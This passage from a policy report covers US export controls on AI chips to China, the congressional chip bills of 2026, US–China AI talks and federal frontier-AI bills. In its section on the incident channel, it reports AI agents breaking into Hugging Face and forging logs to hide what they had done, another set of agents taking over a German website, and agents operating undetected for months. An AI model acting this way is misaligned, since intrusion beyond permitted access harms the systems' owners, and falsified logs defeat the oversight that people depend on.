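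| | H20 | H200 | B200 | Limit for H200-type licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 2,368 | about 15,800 | 36,000 | under 21,000 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 96 | 141 | 180 | none |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 4.0 | 4.8 | 8.0 | under 6.5 |

How much a buyer gains by using an H200 instead of an H20 depends on the work. If a model must read 40 gigabytes from memory for each token, an H200 can generate at most 120 tokens a second for a single user, only 20% more than an H20. In training, where arithmetic speed matters more, the H200's advantage is several times larger.

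The H200 is also better than the H800, the chip on which DeepSeek trained V3. The two calculate equally fast, but the H200 has more than twice the link speed and 76% more memory.

IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published the day before Trump's announcement, argued against the sales. IFP calculated that the H200 had 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's best chip, and that Huawei would not match it before the end of 2027. With H200s, Chinese laboratories could build training clusters as powerful as American ones at about 50% higher cost. IFP expected that, without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much newly made AI computing power as China in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that lead to between 6.7 times and near parity, depending on Chinese demand and on how much American companies use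 Blackwell's four-bit arithmetic, which the H200 lacks.

### The rule of January 2026

The government limited the sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its rules on 15 January, when *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect. The *Revision* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of applications to export certain chips to China and Macau. It covers chips that are below both limits in the table and were already on sale in the United States, including AMD's MI325X. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year.

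Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen the people who use the chips, including remote users, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample before export. Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security said that sales on these terms would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

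The rule also made the 25% easier to collect. It covers only exports from the United States, so chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan have to enter the US first. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs on chips with the same performance at the same time. The tariff gave the 25% a published legal basis, which the 15% on the H20 never had, though critics question whether the tariff is lawful.

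The cap on shipments was generous. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) puts it at nearly 900,000 H200s, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026 and some 440 times the number of chips DeepSeek used for V3. Some of the other conditions were easier to enforce than others. BIS can check Nvidia's American sales figures but has little means of checking who uses a chip in a Chinese data centre. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that buyers could redirect chips once they were in China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations concluded that no policy could both permit such sales and protect national security, and wanted a ban on all AI chip exports to China.

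### Why deliveries were slow

Beijing held up the first sales. After Trump's announcement, Chinese officials called emergency meetings and told technology companies to pause their orders. By mid-January David Sacks had said China was "rejecting" the chip, as Roy (2026) notes in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. Beijing later gave some companies conditional approval but reportedly required them to buy Chinese chips too. McGuire thought the refusals were a negotiating tactic, because Chinese companies badly needed the computing power.

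Washington's terms also caused delays. In February Lutnick told Congress that Nvidia "must live with" the terms. In July Kessler testified that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

ByteDance and Tencent received the first mainland deliveries in August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. This meant Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. At SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.37 kilowatts per chip, including supporting equipment, 100,000 H200s need 137 megawatts.

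Sales then grew faster than Nvidia had forecast. In August it told investors to expect no data centre revenue from China, as Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, but it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If they cost $30,000 each, that was about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number the cap allowed. The sales made up only 2% of Nvidia's revenue, but "very small quantity" was no longer a fair description by the autumn, since 80,000 chips would be about 40 times as many as in the cluster that trained V3.

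On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, adds that the company again left Chinese data centre sales out of its forecast.

Neither side in Washington won a clear victory. As with the H20, Beijing rationed purchases, which limited the dependence Sacks had hoped for. Critics had feared a large influx of computing power, but almost none arrived for most of the year. They could fairly reply that Beijing, rather than the safeguards in the American rule, had prevented the influx.

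### The GAIN AI Act

Congress had tried to restrict such sales before Trump approved them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made Nvidia and AMD offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them in China. The Senate passed it in October 2025, although technology companies objected that it would restrict competition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025).

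Nvidia and the White House lobbied against the measure, and negotiators left it out of the final defence bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported the decision on 3 December, five days before Trump allowed the H200 sales. The same act banned DeepSeek from Pentagon systems but left the president free to license chips for Chinese companies like it.

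Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) claims that the January rule adopted GAIN AI's main principles. The rule did adopt the idea of protecting American supply, but an agency can rewrite its own rule, whereas GAIN AI would have bound the administration by law.

### The four bills of 2026

After the H200 decision, members of both parties tried to put chip controls into law. They concentrated on four bills.

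| Bill | Main requirement | In the package agreed on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | no Blackwell-class chips for China for at least 18 months; 30 days for Congress to block other advanced chip sales | yes |
| Chip Security Act | location tracking or inventory monitoring of advanced chips sent abroad | yes |
| MATCH Act | limits on selling and servicing foreign chipmaking machines in China | yes |
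| Remote Access Security Act | power for the Commerce Department to stop Chinese companies renting restricted chips abroad | not as a separate bill |

#### AI OVERWATCH

Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. His committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026. The bill would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before licensing the sale of chips such as the H200 to China, and Congress could block the sale by joint resolution. The department would have to refuse licences for more powerful chips.

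The January text also dealt with Nvidia's habit of designing chips to fit just under the limits. The department would have had to refuse a licence for any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that reached the thresholds for H200-type chips, even if it was weaker than a Blackwell. The bill would also have cancelled existing licences for China and frozen new ones until the administration sent Congress a strategy for staying ahead in AI.

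Mast took the 30-day review from the law on arms sales. Khawam counts about 300 attempts to block a sale under that law, and none succeeded, because the president can veto a resolution blocking a sale and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. The review would probably stop few H200 sales, though it would force the administration to defend them in public. The ban on stronger chips does not require another vote.

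Banks put a milder version into the Senate's defence bill in July. It cut the ban from two years to 18 months, according to Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news report his office reposted. Banks's own summary does not mention cancelling licences, and presents the act as writing Trump's policy into law. Trump was already refusing to allow Blackwell sales, so the ban would mainly stop him from changing his mind, for example in trade talks. If Trump signed the bill in late December 2026, the ban could expire in mid-2028, about seven months before his term ends.

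#### Tracking, machines and rented chips

The Chip Security Act is meant to detect smuggling after a chip has left the country. A licence records where an exporter said it would send a chip, and officials could use tracking to check whether it stayed there.

A common argument for selling American chips to China is that Chinese customers would otherwise buy from Huawei. The MATCH Act would counter this by limiting how many chips Huawei's suppliers could make, through restrictions on machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Their governments would get 150 days to adopt matching controls. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which is based on Bloomberg's reporting, says negotiators softened the terms so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of facing a complete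 ban. ASML expected China to provide about a fifth of its revenue in 2026.

The Remote Access Security Act covers a gap in the export system, which was built to control shipments, because a Chinese company can rent time on a chip in Malaysia without anything being shipped to China. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies were looking for more such capacity in November because they expected tighter rules. The AI OVERWATCH text in the defence package contains remote-access language backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials, who feared Chinese companies had bought Blackwells through foreign subsidiaries, also issued guidance to close that route.

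#### Supporters and opponents

Banks and Elizabeth Warren led the effort in the Senate, arguing that advanced chips would strengthen China's military. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation backed the three bills included in the package, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared selling the chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

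Nvidia and AMD stood to lose a market worth tens of billions of dollars. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies were lobbying the administration in September to remove or weaken the chip provisions. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the defence bill should not harm the American chip industry. According to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026), China's embassy said the measures would damage global supply chains.

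Sacks objected to AI OVERWATCH on different grounds, agreeing with a social media post that called it an attack on the president's authority. This legal argument is weak because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and presidents control exports under laws that Congress passed. Khawam cites a close precedent from the defence act for 1999, in which Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's because it feared technology was reaching China.

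Some of the opposition in January looked organised. About a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill within two days in similar words, and two of their posts contained the same typing error. Mast blamed Nvidia, but nobody has shown who, if anyone, paid for the posts.

### The Nvidia scandal and the hearings

The bills had broad support by July but no guarantee of passing.

Huang told senators that he had never seen any sign of a link between her and Chinese intelligence and did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*). Whether or not they were true, the allegations mattered to the bills because Huang had been the best-known opponent of export controls. John Moolenaar said that they shone "a whole new light" on Huang's position (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*).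 On the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress was moving toward agreement on limiting chip exports.

House investigators questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him in public two days later. He acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but said the company had followed the export rules, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he failed to appear on 17 December.

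On 30 November, before the hearing, Nvidia said that companies renting out its chips abroad would have to install software that could track the chips for government audits, much as the Chip Security Act would require. At the hearing Banks accused Huang of now claiming to support legislation that Nvidia had spent $5 million opposing a year earlier.

### The agreement of 3 December

House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add three of the bills to the defence act for fiscal 2027, but they still needed the approval of Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing. He had not previously signalled support for the measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. The scandal probably helped persuade him, but it did not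 produce the bills, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved by July.

By mid-October the House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). As of 4 December, leaders had not released the combined text and neither chamber had voted on it. Small changes in the wording of the performance thresholds could make a large difference to which chips count as Blackwell-class.

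Trump's position was unclear. His administration had taken no public stance on the bills by mid-July. Sources cited in *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) said that Trump had approved curbs on Nvidia's sales to China three times and that Lutnick had stalled them. But in November Trump defended limited sales as a way to keep China dependent on American technology, according to *Trump Backs Limited AI Chip Sales to China Despite Security Concerns* (Davis, 2026), a summary of a Wired article. He may have wanted to stop particular abuses while keeping the H200 trade.

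A veto would be hard to sustain. Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than six decades, and it overrode Trump's veto of the 2021 act. The Star's *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms* (2025) reports that the previous act passed the Senate by 77 votes to 20 and the House by 312 to 112. Both margins exceed the two-thirds needed for an override.

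### Did DeepSeek still matter?

Officials had largely stopped citing DeepSeek in arguing for or against chip sales. BIS did not mention it when explaining the H200 rule, nor did Banks when announcing AI OVERWATCH. Scott spoke at the December hearing of a race to control machine intelligence, but did not name DeepSeek in his opening statement, which Hendrix (2026) reproduces in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. In January 2025, by contrast, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had centred their request for H20 controls on the company.

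DeepSeek's record was still relevant. Mast's January text was meant to end the practice that had produced the H800s used for V3, and the Chip Security Act is supposed to detect the kind of smuggling that officials suspect was behind V4. Opponents could have cited V4's support for Huawei's chips. By late 2026, however, legislators could argue about the H200 licences and the Megaspeed case, which both concerned decisions made in Washington and at Nvidia.

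## US–China talks and federal safety bills in 2026

Washington and Beijing bargained over chips and rare earths in 2025 but held no official talks devoted to AI between Trump's inauguration and his visit to Beijing in May 2026. A week before that visit, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* described the May 2024 meeting in Geneva as still the only such talks between the two governments. Talks resumed in September 2026. By December, members of Congress had made three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models.

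### Sixteen months without talks

The available explanations for the gap do not involve DeepSeek. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that their view was "far more laissez-faire" and they did not seem interested. Sullivan was defending his own initiative, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* also found Washington lukewarm about safety talks and more concerned with chip controls.

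Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of president because diplomats and National Security Council staff ran it, rather than offices with the skill to test models and the authority to act on the results.

The dialogue had also stalled before R1 came out, even though Beijing had indicated after Sullivan's August 2024 meeting with China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, that there would be a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. R1 may have made talks less attractive by strengthening the belief that AI was a race, but that is a guess no official has confirmed.

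### Beijing, May 2026

Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing on 14 May 2026, two years to the day after the Geneva meeting. Officials had quietly explored an emergency channel beforehand because Mythos, a new Anthropic model, had alarmed both governments. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon.

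At first only Beijing announced an agreement on AI. On 19 May a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the two leaders had agreed to a government dialogue on the subject, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covered rare earths, beef and 200 Boeing aircraft but not AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* concluded that the leaders had discussed AI only lightly.

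Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed the plan informally in interviews that Geopolitechs reproduces. Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails "when we are competing with each other", though he also said he wanted some.

### Washington, September 2026

Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that Washington hoped to cooperate with China on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information. Washington also planned to complain about distillation at the talks.

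The first exchange was part of trade negotiations. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI at economic talks in New York on 20 September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Both governments later called the session planned for November the "next" one, so they apparently counted New York as the first.

Trump did not want the talks to produce new rules. On 13 September he said that he worried about giving up America's edge over China and that winning would help address AI's risks (ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). On 24 September, hours before he received Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). But prosecutors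 act after someone has broken a law, so they cannot replace testing a model before its release.

Trump added that China took the same position. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the summit, which suggests that he disagreed. But Trump's claim had some basis. Chen reports that China had just signed the Carolina Principles, an agreement among G20 countries that discourages AI-specific regulation.

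The summit still produced an agreement on talks. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists, as the seventh of eight items, a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that this time the White House announced the same two steps, although it called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

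### What the incident channel would do

The channel would let either government quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own country's AI models. Two incidents from 2026 show why that could be useful. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and forged logs to hide what they had done, according to Chen. In the spring, other OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and turned it into a message board for AI agents.

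If such agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing would have seen falsified records and an intrusion from American systems, and might have taken it for an attack by the US government. A prompt call from Washington could have prevented retaliation.

The call would help only if Washington knew about the incident and Beijing believed the explanation. Officials depend on companies to notice what their own agents are doing, and Chen's report warns of agents operating undetected for months. Because a government could order an attack and then call it an accident, the recipient would want technical evidence. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

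As of mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report or what either side should do after a warning. EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria a technical failure could still look like an attack. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend learning from the two countries' military talks on safety at sea. They find that such arrangements can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

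### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent set out a broader agenda on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in charge of them. China's summary of the September agreement mentions neither topic.

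Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also described the agreement as meaning that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The second version is much weaker, because an officer who sent a swarm of drones into battle would satisfy it even if the drones then chose their own targets.

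The Chinese account is even vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) carries the report from the state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. The report does not mention a military agreement. Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding covered only nuclear weapons, but it had a firmer basis because both sides affirmed it in formal language.

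| Meeting | Chinese government's account | American government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | agreement to hold an AI dialogue | no formal announcement; Trump and Bessent discussed it in interviews |
| Washington, September | dialogue and incident channel agreed | the same, under the name "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November | Xi urged coordination and human control of AI | leaders agreed on human involvement in military decisions |

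At the Shenzhen summit, Trump also rejected global regulation that could "control or stifle" AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) paraphrased him. Neither Bessent's remarks afterwards nor Xinhua's report mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue or a start date for the incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

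### Why Washington returned to talks

The reasons reported for the change mostly concern what American models could do, beginning with Mythos. Sullivan said attitudes had changed in "the past few weeks" before the Beijing summit, and Bessent had already warned that AI could be used for large-scale attacks on American banks. The break-in at Hugging Face came two months after the summit, so it cannot explain the decision to talk. Officials had been discussing an emergency channel for incidents since May, and the break-in made it more urgent.

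DeepSeek explains the timing less well. R1 was 16 months old by the Beijing summit. V4 came out only three weeks before the summit, but in CAISI's tests it was far behind the best American model at hacking, the ability that worried officials most. Trump may have been alluding to R1 when he told Fox News that the Chinese had once thought they had a "gigantic lead", but he was boasting that America was now ahead.

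Chinese progress in general did matter to the talks. Chen reports that Washington feared a future Chinese model as capable as Mythos, and Bessent called China "substantially behind us" but very advanced. If Chinese laboratories had been many years behind, Washington would have had less reason to discuss safety with Beijing. DeepSeek helped show that they were close, but so did Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. DeepSeek also appears in the debate over the talks as a sign of common ground, because Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, names DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, in describing an emerging Chinese consensus on AI safety.

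Asia Times reports that some Chinese commentators explained the talks differently, saying Washington asked for them because it feared losing the race. This does not fit the record well, because Beijing announced the dialogue first and its officials repeatedly stressed the talks' importance while preparing for the September summit, according to Chen's sources.

### How much the talks are worth

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, doubted before the September summit that serious talks would go ahead. Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that earlier efforts turned into exchanges of grievances or collapsed over unrelated disputes. Asia Society worries that leaders' support without capable institutions produces "a channel, not a process".

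Neither the United States nor China has a clearly empowered evaluator of AI models. Bessent leads the American side because the dialogue grew out of his trade negotiations, but his team is small and the Treasury has not traditionally played a major part in AI policy. CAISI has the most expertise in testing models but no power over their release. It is also politically weak. In April the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic.

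Others see value in modest arrangements. Samm Sacks of New America expected limited results but told Chen that a way to share observations and monitor incidents together would be an important start. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no breakthrough in September but thought working groups could keep disputes from escalating. A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommended technical exchanges, joint exercises and communication about incidents.

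The talks have at least continued despite disputes over chips. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres, and the meeting went ahead. But so far the two governments have agreed mainly to keep talking. A reporting threshold, a named office on each side and a first test call would be better evidence of progress than another summit statement.

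The goals of the talks are also disputed. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants agreements that would limit China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on American abilities, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Brookings disagrees with that approach, and Trump has ruled out even modest constraints for now.

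### Three proposals on frontier AI

At home, Trump signed an order in June 2026 that addresses the same risks by encouraging developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. Security agencies and CAISI would test the models' hacking abilities against a classified benchmark. Asia Society calls this effectively the first federal framework for classified evaluation of frontier models. The order partly reverses the 2025 retreat from safety policy, although it focuses on hacking and companies can decline.

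Members of Congress wanted mandatory powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main backer | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat | no binding federal safety standards |
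| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat | government approval before release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | discussion draft with one Republican backer | evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended harm to others, possible limits on how fast abilities grow |

All three bills go further than Biden's Executive Order 14110, which did not let officials stop a release. They would also leave stronger state laws in place, the opposite of what OpenAI, Google and a16z had requested for the AI Action Plan. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, as long as the time between the releases of R1 and Kimi K3.

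Opponents of federal rules can use Trump's argument that checks on American companies would help China. Bessent justified it on safety grounds after Shenzhen, saying that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Asia Society notes that some see even the voluntary reviews as a first step toward licensing. Open weights strengthen the opponents' case, because an American regulator could delay an OpenAI model but could not stop DeepSeek from publishing model weights in Hangzhou.

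Supporters of regulation also cite competition with China. In 2026 the administration pressed Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Schiff and other Democratic senators had complained that unpredictability pushes customers toward Chinese open-weight models, and clear legal rules could reduce it. But Schiff's own bill would require approval before release, and long delays could also push customers toward Chinese models.

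The race argument applies most strongly to the SAFE AI Act's possible limits on the growth of AI abilities, since limits on American companies alone would let Chinese companies catch up. An agreement binding both countries, as McGuire proposes, would answer that objection. Chen reports that Chinese state-linked media have also demanded that any limits on frontier AI apply equally to both countries' models. Negotiators would still need a way to check that each side was complying.

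## Testing whether DeepSeek changed US policy

DeepSeek could have changed the direction of US policy for longer than it held officials' attention. The testable claim is that after the DeepSeek shock, US policy moved further toward acceleration, and away from safety and talks, than it would have otherwise. Comparing policy before and after January 2025 can't settle this, because Trump took office on the day DeepSeek released R1, so any difference could be due to the change from Biden to Trump.

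### Four tests

Timing is the easiest thing to check. If officials announced or promised a measure before 27 January 2025, the selloff cannot have caused it, though it may have made the measure larger or easier to defend.

A second test is whether the measure's text, or its author at the time, cites DeepSeek. A citation is weaker evidence than it looks, because people also cite a rival to justify what they already wanted. By Bayes' rule, a citation multiplies the odds that DeepSeek was a cause by

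P(citation if DeepSeek was a cause) ÷ P(citation if it was not)

Suppose officials reacting to DeepSeek would mention it 90% of the time, and officials with other motives would mention it 60% of the time because it helps their case. If the chance that officials were reacting to DeepSeek started at 50%, a mention would raise it only to 60%, while silence would lower it to 20%. These percentages are invented, but whenever mentioning DeepSeek is easy and popular, silence is stronger evidence than a mention. Diplomacy is an exception, since officials may avoid naming a Chinese company before a summit.

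The third test is whether another cause would have been enough to produce the change. This test takes the most judgement, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2025 without R1. The main alternative causes are the election, trade bargaining and company lobbying. The final test is whether the change lasted until December 2026. A lasting change is not evidence that DeepSeek caused it, but a measure that officials reversed within months did little to change the direction of policy.

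| Measure | Type | Promised before 27 January 2025? | DeepSeek cited at the time? | Sufficient other cause? | Lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Biden's AI order, and the order of 23 January 2025 | safety, reduced | yes | only afterwards | yes: the election | mostly |
| First device bans, January–March 2025 | restriction, tightened | only the Navy's | yes | no | yes |
| Refusal to sign the Paris declaration, February 2025 | safety, reduced | no | no | yes: Trump's existing views | yes |
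| H20 licence requirement, April 2025 | restriction, tightened | no | by legislators | unclear | no |
| End of the diffusion rule, May 2025 | restriction, loosened | no | no | yes: industry objections, Gulf deals | yes |
| AI Safety Institute turned into CAISI, June 2025 | safety, reduced | partly | no | yes, except for tests of foreign models | yes |
| H20 and H200 sales to China, from July 2025 | restriction, loosened | no | by opponents | yes: trade talks, lobbying | partly |
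| Data centre permitting order, July 2025 | acceleration | partly | no | yes: Trump's energy policy | yes |
| Support for open-weight models, July 2025 | acceleration | no | no | unclear | yes, with little money |
| Pentagon ban on DeepSeek, December 2025 | restriction, tightened | no | yes | no | yes |
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | acceleration | no | by companies | yes: lobbying | yes |
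| No AI talks until May 2026 | talks, reduced | already stalled | no | yes: the change of president | no |

Only the device bans and the Pentagon ban meet all four tests, and both restrict who may use DeepSeek. The Navy's ban is an odd case because of the cut-off date, since it came after R1's release but before the selloff. The acceleration measures, the cuts in safety policy and the gap in talks all fail at least one test.

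The strongest evidence against the claim comes from the measures that began in Trump's first week. The Lexington Institute's *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China* describes revoking Biden's order as fulfilling a campaign pledge. Data centre policy barely changed at first, since Trump left Biden's week-old infrastructure order in force (Winston & Strawn, 2025). The AI Action Plan came out "right on schedule" under Trump's January order, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

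IAPP also compared the plan with comments from 755 organisations. It found that the plan went further than the comments on export controls, chip manufacturing and military AI, and attributed this mainly to the administration's own priorities. This is evidence against lobbying as the source of those passages, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek shaped the administration's priorities.

### Hard cases

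The H20 requirement is the chip rule that DeepSeek is most likely to have helped bring about. But officials were already considering the restriction, so DeepSeek probably only hastened it, and they dropped it within three months.

Trump's January review is enough to explain CAISI's narrower safety mandate, but DeepSeek is a likely reason for the office's new task of testing foreign models. That task added testing at an office that was otherwise losing part of its safety role, so the change fits neither "toward acceleration" nor "away from safety".

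Even the Pentagon ban is a less clear case than it looks in the table. Josh Gottheimer, who sponsored the first House bill against DeepSeek, said China had tried "many, many" times to infiltrate the United States through software (Confino, 2025). If he saw DeepSeek as the latest of many cases, Congress might well have banned some other Chinese model a year or two later, even without DeepSeek.

A Select Committee hearing in June 2025 is hard to code. John Moolenaar opened it by declaring "a new Cold War" with AI at its centre (Newsday, 2025). Raja Krishnamoorthi then played a scene from *The Matrix* in which humans fight a rogue AI army (U.S. Congress, 2025). He warned that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which is AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Representative Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country, "including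 our own", might lose control of such a system, and South Dakota's Dusty Johnson thought the testimony had scared many members (Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*). A word count would put this hearing under racing, but several speakers also worried about safety, and fear of China had helped bring them to the subject.

Trump's 2026 order on testing models before release offers a rare chance to measure the effect of the race argument. He postponed a similar order because he did not want anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to a news report reposted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). He signed an order less than two weeks later, so the argument caused only a short delay, though it may also have helped to keep the scheme voluntary.

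Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that an AI safety protocol with China was possible only because the United States was ahead, Axios reported. By that logic, R1 could have delayed safety talks by making the US lead look small, but the talks had already stalled before its release.

### If restriction counts as racing

The answer depends heavily on what counts as racing. Power plants and lighter rules count if the aim is to speed up America, and chip controls also count if the aim is to slow China down. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks giving a third definition, in which America wins when "the world runs on the American technology stack", so that selling chips to China also counts as racing.

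| Meaning of racing | Measures toward it | Measures away from it | Toward it and meeting all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up American AI | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus denying chips to China and keeping its AI out of government | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Speeding up American AI, spreading American technology, keeping Chinese AI out of government | 7 | 1 | 2 |

The second definition adds the device bans, the Pentagon ban and the H20 requirement to the evidence for the claim. It also adds counterexamples, because ending the diffusion rule and allowing chip sales count as moves away from racing. Under Sacks's definition, those two decisions support the claim and the H20 requirement is the counterexample.

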